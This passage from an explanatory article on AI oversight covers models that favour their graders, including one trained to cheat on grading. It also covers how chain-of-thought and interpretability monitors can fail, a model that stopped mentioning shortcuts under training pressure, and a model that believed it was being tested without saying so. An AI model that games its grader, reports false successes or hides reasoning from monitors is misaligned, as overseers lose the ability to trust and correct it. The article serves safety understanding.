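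Højmark and colleagues tested the method on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on its grading. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training, so the method seems to measure something real. But the o3 versions had received no safety training, so their results don't show how strongly any released model favors its grader.

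This tendency could make silent errors worse. If a developer trained an agent using grades from a judge that is misled by confident language, as Advani's was, training could reward false successes and make them more convincing. Højmark and colleagues did not test customer service agents, so this remains a plausible risk rather than an explanation of the false successes Advani counted.

Safety science offers a closer precedent for this than hardware does. Suppose a hospital disciplines nurses for every medication error they report, and reports fall from 50 a month to 20. The managers see an improvement, although the nurses may be giving as many wrong doses as before. Aviation separated reports from penalties, and Google follows a similar principle by not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. Google can still penalize a shortcut it finds by checking the model's work.

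Unlike a nurse who knowingly hides an error, a model may stop mentioning shortcuts only because training favored reasoning without certain words. Developers therefore can't assume that it intends to deceive, or that it will go on writing useful reasoning. A 2026 replication study with 11 models, *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found that models often write out reasoning they don't need for the task. They probably learned this habit in the later stages of training, and they could lose it if developers trained them against a monitor.

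### What makes agents easier to inspect

Agents can leave unusually detailed records. Facebook's engineers had to reconstruct the instructions core 59 had executed, whereas an agent's transcript already lists its steps. The records Anthropic searched for intrusions also included logs from subagents, the helpers an agent starts for parts of a task. But these records help only if someone examines the right ones. Anthropic's first search, which relied on an AI agent to finish quickly, missed the fourth intrusion.

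Developers can also easily copy an agent. A company can't create two identical employees, give them opposite beliefs about whether the boss is watching, and compare how honest they are. Højmark and colleagues did almost that with o3, but their method alters the copies, so the results may not hold for the original.

Finally, researchers can partly read a model's internal activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one copy of a model to describe the original's activations in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. They used this method to find that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but hadn't said so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a fluent description could be wrong, just as an agent's fluent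 closing message can. They therefore used other methods to confirm what they found.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is cautious about relying on such tools. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has turned from trying to explain models completely, which proved difficult, to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

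Part of Lindsey's reason is that reading a model's output and written reasoning may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors that work by translating a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defense.

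Simpler tools have limits too. Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons, the small units that make up a model, to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Companies that rent a model depend on the supplier for this kind of monitoring. The supplier also has to be careful about using the results in training, because a model penalized for suspicious activations might learn to produce different ones and keep the behavior, much as Google's model stopped mentioning some of its shortcuts.
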